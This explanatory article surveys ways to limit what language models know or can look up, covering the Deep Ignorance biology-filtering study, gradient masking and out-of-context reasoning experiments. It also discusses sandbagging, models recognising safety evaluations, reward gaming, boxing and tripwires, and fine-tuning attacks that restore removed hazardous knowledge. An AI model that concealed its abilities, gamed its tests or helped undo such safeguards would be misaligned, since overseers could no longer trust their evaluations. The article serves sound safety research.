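# Limiting what an AI system can know or look up in development and testing, and whether it can tell

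## What it means to limit what a model knows or can look up

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often restrict the information a model can use. They may delete documents before the model trains on them, train specific knowledge out of a finished model, instruct it to ignore something, or cut off its access to the web. The result is a *restricted model*, while a *comparison model* is built in the same way but without the restriction. For any such restriction, we can ask whether it works, whether an outsider can tell the restricted model from an unrestricted one, and whether the restricted model itself can tell.

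### Where a model's information comes from

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called *weights*, or parameters. During pretraining, the longest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses certain requests. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model has a *knowledge cutoff*, a date after which its training data should contain nothing.

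Nobody can read a list of facts from a model's weights. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, describes what training stores as probability distributions rather than precise records. When a question arrives, the model uses its weights to compute a long series of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which produce the answer. The weights stay the same from question to question, but the activations change. A fact can be stored in the weights and still not appear in the answer, because the question has to trigger its retrieval. For this reason, as *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out, finding where the weights hold a fact leaves a good deal unexplained.

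A model also gets information from the *prompt*, which is all the input it receives at the time of use, including the user's question, the developer's standing instructions and any pasted documents. The model may not use a fact even when it is in the prompt. Liang and colleagues note that models attend more to the beginning and end of a long input and tend to neglect the middle. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, adds that models often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what training stored in their weights.

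The remaining source is tools, such as a search engine, which let a model fetch information it never learned. According to *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), a tool's result stays outside the model until it is added to the prompt. A web page is therefore first an external record and then part of the input, an overlap that *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a "dual identity" problem. Because the page starts outside the model, anyone setting a limit can filter search results before the model reads them.

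### Four places to set a limit

A developer can use *training-data filtering* to remove chosen documents before training, so that their contents never enter the model's weights. If the model already exists, the developer can use *unlearning*, which changes the weights so that the model no longer shows the chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. A developer or tester can also instruct the model in the prompt to answer as if it had never heard of something. To limit what the model can look up, a tester can switch search off or screen the results against a *blocklist*, a list of words, documents or web addresses to keep out.

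These options differ a lot in the resources they require and in who can use them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that filtering requires large datasets, heavy computation and access to the training pipeline. In practice, only the developer can do it. Unlearning requires access to the weights. Anyone can write an instruction, and whoever runs a test decides which tools the model gets.

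A pair of formulas in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) helps to show where each limit acts. For a model that answers question *q* from its weights alone (*closed-book*), the chance of answer *a* is simply

P(a | q)

and the weights determine it. For a model that can consult a collection of documents *D* (*open-book*), the chance becomes

P(a | q, D) = Σ P(a | q, d) × P_ret(d | q, D)

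where the sum runs over every document *d* in the collection, and P_ret is the chance that the search returns that document. Filtering and unlearning alter the weights, and with them both P(a | q) and P(a | q, d). A blocklist leaves the weights alone and removes documents from *D*. An instruction adds one more condition to the right of the bar.

In an invented example, a filtered model has a 2% chance of naming the right person closed-book. It then gets a search engine that finds a page with the answer 90% of the time, and it copies the answer correctly from such a page 95% of the time. Its chance of being right is now 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 86%. The limit has failed even though the filter worked as intended, because the model can look the answer up. Blocking the page brings the figure back to 2%, but it makes little difference to a comparison model that already has the answer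 in its weights.

### Why anyone would want to

The highest-stakes reason to limit what a model knows is to prevent misuse. A developer may not want a model to help someone make a weapon, and fine-tuning it to refuse is fragile. *Understanding AI from the Inside* relays the argument that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it, so further training can undo it. Filtering the training data is appealing because the capability never forms.

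Test validity is a more everyday concern. A model can see the answers to a test in its training data or find them on the web during the test, and then the test no longer measures its ability.

Some researchers want a model whose knowledge ends at an earlier date. If the model does not already know what happened last year, they can score its forecasts about last year immediately, instead of waiting a year to score forecasts about next year. A model whose knowledge ends in a past decade would also let them check what it can work out about later events.

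Finally, designers may want to keep a system from learning how they score it, because a system that understands its scoring can aim at the score and neglect the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess. The robot might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

How strong a limit must be, and how long it must last, depends on which of these purposes it serves. A limit meant to prevent misuse may have to withstand a determined person who can fine-tune a copy of the weights. A search restriction during an exam only has to last until the exam ends. When a test simulates an earlier date, one stray sentence about the outcome can spoil a question. If the aim is to hide the scoring, the limit has to withstand the system itself.

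### Boxing, stunting and blinding

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed what he called capability control, which means preventing harm by limiting what an AI can do rather than shaping its goals. Two of his methods are most relevant here.

*Boxing* restricts a system's channels to the world. In a commentary on Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher divides it into physical and informational containment. Physical containment removes things like robotic arms, and may call for a Faraday cage, because a machine could generate radio waves by moving electrons in its processors. Informational containment limits what flows in and out. In the extreme case, people type queries on a teletype and the machine replies only "yes" or "no". Bostrom was sceptical even of that, because a clever system might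 manipulate the people using it, although Danaher grants that this would be difficult with one-word answers. In 2012, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had already examined a milder version in *Thinking inside the box*, an article about an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties in controlling even that.

*Stunting* means restricting a system's faculties or its information, for example by giving it slower hardware, less memory, or more limited data. Bostrom saw a dilemma in this, because a system stunted too much is just dumb software, while one stunted too little overcomes the restrictions.

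In these terms, taking away a model's web search is a form of boxing, while filtering and unlearning are forms of stunting. These categories fit only loosely. Danaher notes that limiting a system's data overlaps with informational containment, and Bostrom was worried about machines far more capable than people, whereas most limits today have more modest aims, such as making a test fair.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes a related idea called *blinding*, which is to train a system so that it cannot represent some chosen part of its environment, or to penalise any mutual information between the system and that part (a measure of how much one reveals about the other). The obvious part to choose is the process that generates the reward, because a system that does not understand how its reward comes about would have a harder time gaming it.

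All of these methods could fail if a very capable system can infer much from little. In Danaher's summary of the argument, restricting an AI to facts about peptide chemistry could fail because the data may contain circumstantial facts that nobody noticed, because it may bear on other fields in ways that nobody understands yet, or because the system may reason its way to conclusions without needing data at all. In a comment thread under *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, one reader proposed that an AI should never see any program code. Another replied that a grasp of structure is probably part of general intelligence, so the system might build something equivalent in its own memory.

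*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post, disputes the strong form of this worry, in which a mind starts from nothing and infers everything from almost no data. The post argues that all learning builds on earlier learning. That seems right about a blank mind, but it is less reassuring about a filtered language model, which has trained on an enormous amount of text and lacks one topic. The risk then depends on how much the remaining text reveals about that topic. To recover what was removed, the model would need *out-of-context reasoning*, which means drawing a conclusion from facts spread across training documents, none of which is in the prompt. Researchers can measure this skill, so they don't have to settle the question from first principles.

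### Five models and the president of 1936

Suppose a tester asks five models, none with web access, a harmless question: who was president of the United States in 1936? One answers "Franklin D. Roosevelt", and the other four answer "I don't know".

| Model | Where the limit sits | Is the name in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Training data: it never read who held the office | No, unless it can work the name out |
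| Unlearned | Trained weights: its developer removed the fact | Perhaps, in some suppressed form |
| Instructed | Prompt: a line tells it to ignore the fact | Yes |
| Concealing | No limit on its information: it withholds the answer | Yes |
| Unrestricted | None | Yes |

The concealing model is *sandbagging*, which means scoring below its ability on a test, by choice or by training.

Suppose the tester picks one of the five models at random without knowing which. Before the question, each has a probability of one in five. The reply "I don't know" rules out the unrestricted model. The other four would each almost certainly give that reply, so each now has a probability of one in four. The tester has learned that some restriction kept the model from giving the name, but not which restriction, and asking the same question a hundred times would not change that.

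Models that lack a fact often state a falsehood confidently, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes, so the filtered model might well have said "Herbert Hoover". Training may or may not have taught it to say "I don't know". Apparent ignorance can also have an innocent explanation, such as the text in the prompt. *KScope* (2025) sorts a model's knowledge of a question into consistent, conflicting or absent. It tested nine models on four sets of questions and found that supporting documents mostly helped. In some cases, though, the added text led the model to guess at random, and the share of "absent" knowledge rose even though the weights had not changed.

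To tell the causes apart, the tester has to change something other than the number of repetitions. Deleting the instruction should make the instructed model give the name and leave the other models' answers unchanged. Asking about related facts can also help, because a model that can say who proposed the New Deal, and who took office in 1933 and stayed until 1945, has what it needs to work out the answer for 1936. Pasting in an encyclopedia entry doesn't help, because the filtered model can copy a name from it as easily as the others can.

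Other methods need more access to the model. *Elicitation* covers any way of getting a model to show knowledge it doesn't show by default, including fine-tuning it and watching how quickly it regains the answer. A *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the model's activations, may find traces of Roosevelt in a model that never names him. *From Parameters to Answers* warns that if altering an internal state changes the answer, this shows that the answer depends on that state, but not yet what role the information in it plays. A model that conceals what it knows remains the hardest case, since if it withholds one answer, it may withhold related ones too.

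### Lacking, restricted, or on test

So far the outsider has done the detecting. What the model itself can recognise is three separate questions, which are easy to confuse.

A model might recognise that it lacks some knowledge, as the filtered model does when it responds "I don't know" about 1936 but answers confidently about 1836. This requires only some sense of where its reliable knowledge ends. Every model has gaps, including everything after its knowledge cutoff, and hardly any of them exist because someone wanted to hide a particular fact.

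To recognise that someone deliberately restricted it, a model has to identify the cause of its limits. The instructed model can read about the restriction in its prompt, but the filtered model would need to infer it from the pattern of what it doesn't know. It might notice that it can name the loser of the 1936 election, Alf Landon, and every president before and after the winner, but not the winner, and that such a precise gap would not ordinarily arise by chance.

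A model might also recognise that it is being tested. This is *evaluation awareness*, the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. The signs of a test include a quiz format, an artificial scenario, or a question nobody would ask for any other reason. Evaluation awareness and recognising a restriction are both part of *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. Bostrom's scheme already relied on systems lacking evaluation awareness, because one of his other methods was the tripwire, a test that runs without the system's knowledge and shuts it down if it crosses a set limit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concedes that a capable enough agent might recognise such a test.

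Each can occur without the others. The instructed model can recognise a restriction even though it has no gap. When a customer chats with the filtered model, the model has both a gap and a restriction, but it is not being tested.

To study whether a model recognises gaps in its knowledge, researchers compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. To study whether it recognises tests, they show it a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and count how often it sorts them correctly. Detection of deliberate restriction is harder to study. Models have read about AI developers, so even an unrestricted model may guess that its makers filtered something and answer yes when asked "has anyone removed something from your training data?" A yes from the restricted model is therefore evidence only if an unrestricted comparison model says yes less often to the same question.

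Most of the alarm so far is about models recognizing when they are being tested. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the scientific assessment of that name, lists as a critical finding that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from deployment, which makes the evaluations less reliable. That finding does not address whether a model would notice a gap in its knowledge or suspect that someone had put it there. In the example, the unrestricted model could recognize the quiz as a test as readily as the other four.

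## Deep Ignorance: filtering biology text out of training data

In August 2025, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, published a test of training-data filtering. They trained several language models from scratch, some without text on one area of biology, and then tried to give those models the missing knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen what users ask and what the model answers. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune a copy, and nobody can recall it. The paper cites several earlier studies in which a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid safeguards added after training (a step is one update of the weights from a small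 batch of text). The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained without the filtered biology text would withstand more fine-tuning.

### A blocklist and a classifier

Filtering a subject out of training data requires examples of that subject. Deep Ignorance took its examples from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark whose questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves but to cover things a person would probably need to know before doing something dangerous. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the subjects its questions cover and 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast.

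The first stage of the filter is a keyword blocklist. The team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers on the target subjects, then asked it whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences came from papers on the target subjects, which left 6,178 terms. This stage flags any training document that contains two or more of them. It only matches text, so it takes almost no compute, and about 92% of documents pass without further review.

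In the second stage, a small classifier called ModernBERT estimates how likely each flagged document is to be on the target subject. Because the WMDP papers are all scientific articles and web text comes in many forms, the team also trained the classifier on versions of the papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles. The filter removes a document if any part of it gets a probability above about 1%.

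Running both stages over all the training data would add 0.83% to the computation of one training run. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

The blocklist also filters out a lot of ordinary biology, because its terms include "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". On a set of labelled documents, it flagged 98% of those on the target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject.

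The team used the classifier for only one of the study's two main filtered models, and only in the final phase of training. Both models trained first on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of academic papers and worked instructions. In the first phase, the team used the blocklist alone for both models and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the total, or roughly 34.5 million documents. For the "strong filter" model, they did the same in the final phase and removed 9.36%. For the "weak filter" model, they ran the flagged documents from the final phase through the classifier and restored about half of them, removing 4.96%. The two models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training.

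### Scores with and without the filter

Every model in the study has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens with the same settings. The team repeated a little of the remaining data to make up for text the filter removed. The comparison model was trained on the unfiltered data. This design isolates the effect of filtering much better than comparing two companies' models, which differ in many other ways.

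The models are weak even by the standards of 2025. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so that there would be some knowledge for filtering to remove, and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. All the WMDP-Bio tests below use four-option questions, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
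| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust subset (868 questions) | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, fill-in subset (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, an exam on 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering seems to reduce general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowered MMLU scores by less than two points, and the weak filter caused no notable loss. The weak filter's higher average score is probably not a real benefit. It comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team trained two of the models a little more on multiple-choice exams. O'Brien and colleagues concede that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

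Filtering lowered the models' scores on the full WMDP-Bio set by 12 or 13 points but left them well above chance. Either the models retained a fair amount of knowledge about the subject, or something other than knowledge was raising their scores.

### How much of a WMDP score is knowledge

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, without any knowledge of biology. To find questions whose options reveal the answer, Deep Ignorance tested three other models on the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose the right option on the same 405 questions. Independent random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. The robust subset excludes these 405 questions, on which the unfiltered model had scored 73% and even the strong-filter model had scored 49%.

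The fill-in subset goes further and never shows the model the options side by side. The tester gives the model the question, *q*, followed by one option at a time, and works out how probable the model finds that option as a continuation. For an option *a* made of *n* tokens, the score is

score(a) = (1/n) × Σ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the option. Dividing by *n* keeps short options from winning just because they are short. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the options.

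On the fill-in subset, the strong-filter model performs at chance. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, describes the best filters as reducing WMDP-Bio performance to nearly random chance, which is fair for this subset but not for the robust one. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model beats chance by 18 points and the filtered models by 9 or 10, so about half of the margin remains. The fill-in subset is also hard enough that the unfiltered model scores only 36%, which makes the strong-filter model's chance-level score less impressive.

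The remaining margin could have several explanations. Some questions may contain clues to the answer that only one or two of the three models used, and the blocklist may have missed some documents. The filtered models may also be inferring answers from the general biology left in their training data. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

The team ruled out one other explanation for the drop, that the filter had also removed exam-style text and so made the models worse at multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, which they had also filtered with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

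WMDP and the study test whether a model can recall facts, not whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous project, which takes much more than answering quiz questions.

### Training the knowledge back in

*Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with *circuit breaking*, applied to the finished model trained on unfiltered data. Circuit breaking trains small add-on modules so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations for harmless text stay the same. This disrupts the model's processing of the unwanted subject. Before any tampering, the two methods were about equally effective at suppressing the knowledge, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on fill-in questions.

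The team then fine-tuned the models on the papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Every model's WMDP score rose. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training, but the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no special biology content also undid the circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

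The computing needed for ten thousand steps is not much protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for very little money. They think the real obstacle is finding suitable text. WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and an attacker would need material that is harder to find. That argument is reasonable for an amateur, but a well-funded group with its own experts might not have much trouble getting the text.

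*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the result itself, using the study's public models. It argues that the speed of fine-tuning depends on how a network's weights are arranged as well as on what they store. Suppose a toy model's output is a single weight, *w*. The same output can be written as 0.01 × *v*, where *v* is 100 times *w*. The two versions behave identically, but a fine-tuning step at the same learning rate moves the second version's output 10,000 times less, because the factor of 0.01 shrinks both the gradient and the effect of the update. According to the paper, changing the arrangement of the unfiltered model's weights reproduces, with little compute, the resistance that the strong-filter model had shown.

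If that holds up, slow relearning is poor evidence that knowledge is missing, because a model trained on all of the text can be made to relearn just as slowly. In that case, the filter itself may also add little resistance to tampering. The objection doesn't affect the closed-book scores, so of the study's two main claims, the one about the filtered models' knowledge looks safer than the one about their resistance to tampering.

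Researchers have also tried adding to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues put false biology in the final phase of training, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. It didn't work, and the false documents often raised WMDP scores. The team suspects that biological-sounding text, even when false, made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with medical text. They trained a model on a filtered corpus and interleaved steps that made it worse at predicting medical writing. At one billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. However, this result measures relearning speed, and that measure is now in dispute.

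Filtering seems to be better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues ran similar attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. They guess that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular document.

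### Giving the model the missing text

A filtered model can still answer questions using text in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of WMDP-Bio papers, each with its answer in the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but close to the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. In the notation used earlier, filtering lowered P(a | q) to roughly the level of guessing and barely changed P(a | q, d).

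Circuit breaking did much better here because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards could not answer reliably even when the answer was in the prompt. But when the team first fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract, no safeguard or combination of safeguards worked.

The open-book test favors the attacker because the model always has the right passage. EleutherAI compares it to a search engine that never returns anything irrelevant. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool can read it without a model's help, so the extra danger may be limited. I would add that a model might still help by explaining a technical paper that the person couldn't understand alone.

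The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. It could run one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a specialist database only for users it has vetted. Developers of open-weight models cannot control access this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates filtering as one of the most durable defences available but advises against relying on it alone because of the open-book problem. It adds that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which capabilities.

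### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering depends on accurate labels, because the model learns in full from any unwanted document the filter misses and loses useful knowledge if the filter removes too much. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested *selective gradient masking*, which tolerates labeling errors better than filtering does. This method leaves the unwanted text in the training data and controls where in the network the model stores what it learns from that text.

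Training works by computing a gradient for each example, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to every weight. Masking means setting some of those changes to zero. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, and then treat documents according to their labels:

- When a document is confidently labelled as on the subject, only the reserved part changes.
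- When a document is confidently labelled as off the subject, the model runs with the reserved part switched off, so that it learns to manage without it.
- All other documents train the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, and the knowledge in them goes too.

Unlabelled documents on the subject do less damage than one might expect because of an effect that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) call absorption in *Gradient Routing*. Once the reserved part of the network is good at the subject, it also helps predict unlabelled text on that subject, which lowers the prediction error and leaves the rest of the network little to learn. In one experiment, they confined learning about the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations. The words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became closely associated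 with that position, though nobody had routed them there.

Shilov and colleagues measured the benefit with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They wanted to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

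They then tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They labeled the articles using Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which is imperfect. They compared masking with a filter that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Masking took about 5 or 6% more computation.

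Masking did not beat strict filtering at preventing relearning. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed about 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model with the looser filter needed 85 million, and one treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed only 13 million. Masking's advantages are that it copes better with bad labels and keeps more of the neighbouring subjects. These models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the evidence is how well they predict text rather than what questions they can answer. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method to share filtering's open-book weakness.

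A single training run yields two models, one with the knowledge and one without. This is useful in practice because a developer could offer the full version to trusted researchers, and anyone studying the restricted version can compare it with a closely matched model.

Masking in this form requires training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They add new experts, move the hazardous knowledge into them by further training, and remove them before release. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4% and the MMLU score by about five points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the WMDP-Bio score was 42.8%, while the score of a version treated with RMU had risen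 from 44.1% to 78.3%. Removing the experts had a less durable effect on another model, Intern-S2, where the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

In that comparison, they fine-tuned the model with the new experts still attached, then removed the experts along with whatever they had learned. The result shows that a developer's own later training won't fully restore the knowledge. It doesn't cover fine-tuning by someone who downloads the released model, which comes without those experts.

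### Who filters production models

O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that mention filtering training data for harmful content, including the technical report for Google's Gemma 3 and the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. They found that, as of August 2025, none of these developers had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they checked the effect. EleutherAI makes the same complaint about the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. By December 2025, Shilov and colleagues were describing filtering as increasingly common among frontier developers. These are other researchers' readings of the companies' documents, and they do not establish what developers do with the models of late 2026.

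Developers of biological models, which train on genetic or protein sequences rather than prose, have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and that ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

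Without such details, an outsider can't conclude much from a chatbot's WMDP score, whether high or low. O'Brien and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and it scored 61% on WMDP-Bio, higher than their own unfiltered model. Whatever Google removed, plenty of this material seems to have remained. But Google might have been filtering for something else, and there is no public unfiltered Gemma 3 to compare it with.

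It is also unclear how the results carry over to much larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, which found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If documents missed by a filter work the same way, larger models need more accurate filters. But according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a 2026 study by Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more in the larger ones. Poisoned documents are designed to have an effect, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of virology text that a filter misses. The models in the 2026 study were also much smaller than production models.

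### Could the filtered models report the gap?

Deep Ignorance doesn't show whether a model can tell that its training data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the chat training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because their tests only required the models to choose among four answers. If asked whether anyone had removed something from its training data, such a model would continue the text in some plausible way, and there would be little reason to treat the continuation as a report about itself. The team also didn't compare the models' confidence with their accuracy on the missing subject, so we don't know whether they were less confident on that subject than on others.

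The filtered and unfiltered models are both public, so someone could give them identical chat training and ask them the same questions about what knowledge they lack.

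## Models that work out facts withheld from their training

Filtering removes documents that state a fact, but the remaining documents may still contain clues to it. For example, a standard laboratory protocol might reveal part of the information that a developer deleted elsewhere. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could piece such clues together in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that together implied a fact but never stated it, then asked the models about it.

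This ability is the *inductive* form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model finds the fact that explains many separate observations from its training. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) also counts it as out-of-context reasoning when a model silently combines a few facts it has learned. In one of his examples, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and must answer without writing anything first. To do so, it has to combine her birth year, 1989, with that year's winner, Camilo José Cela.

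### The unnamed city

In their best-known experiment, each training document gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place with a code name, such as "City 50337". One document gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, and another gave its distance to Santiago as 11,800 km. The team added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that the model couldn't just match it to a memorised figure. They also left out known cities within 2,000 km of the coded one, because nearby cities would have made the task too easy.

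A single distance places the unknown city somewhere on a large circle around the known one. The table compares three clues, two from the team and one invented, with the approximate true distances for three candidate cities.

| Known city | Distance in the clue | Paris | London | Halifax, Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 16,900 km | 16,950 km | 17,000 km | 16,800 km |
| Santiago | 11,800 km | 11,650 km | 11,650 km | 8,700 km |
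| Cairo (invented) | 3,200 km | 3,200 km | 3,500 km | 8,050 km |

All three candidates fit the Sydney clue, given the possible error. The Santiago clue rules out Halifax, and the Cairo clue rules out London. Only Paris fits all three clues, although no single document identifies it. The real training data compared each unnamed city with 500 known ones.

Each model learned about five unnamed cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) from 5,045 training examples per city. The team then asked which city a code name stood for, what country it was in and what people ate there. The prompt contained no distances, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Across ten separately trained copies, GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time. On five-option food questions whose wrong answers came from nearby countries, it gave the correct option a 57% probability, compared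 with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did much better on the questions about the cities.

A model might answer "Paris" to any question about a mystery city simply because Paris is famous. To check for this, the team measured how often the models gave the same answer for the other code names. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the results with those of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Some of these questions offered only cities in the same country, such as Marseille and Lyon. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines.

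The team also put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which did no better than its baseline on the city questions. GPT-3.5 apparently couldn't do the geometry from the distances in its prompt, which suggests the fine-tuned models had worked out the locations during training.

### Where the effect was weak

Treutlein and colleagues ran four other tasks.

| Task | What a training document shows | What the model has to work out |
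|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | Whether the coin is biased, and how strongly |
| Functions | An input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The formula |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced the data |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each hidden variable |

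GPT-3.5 did well on parity, giving the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its results on functions were erratic. It stated the formula *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but failed on *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. In a separate run with larger numbers, it could state *x* + 883. On the mixture task, where the data had no names to attach a conclusion to, it beat the baseline but performed poorly.

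The coin task shows how many documents a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% reliability, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. When asked which of the two a coin was, every model favoured 80%, but models trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. That difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. Only GPT-4 could reliably tell a biased coin from a fair one.

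GPT-4 did better on average than GPT-3.5 in all four tasks given to both. (The team skipped GPT-4 on functions because of the cost.) Larger models may be better at working out withheld facts, but the two models may also differ in design and fine-tuning method. The evidence from Meta's Llama 3 is mixed. When the team asked directly for the parity variables, the 8-billion-parameter version beat the 70-billion-parameter one.

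Success with cities also depended on how famous they were. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby cities in Turkey. It also had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, so the team chose five very well-known cities. The standing instructions also helped by telling the model that each code represented a real city.

### What the fine-tuning changes

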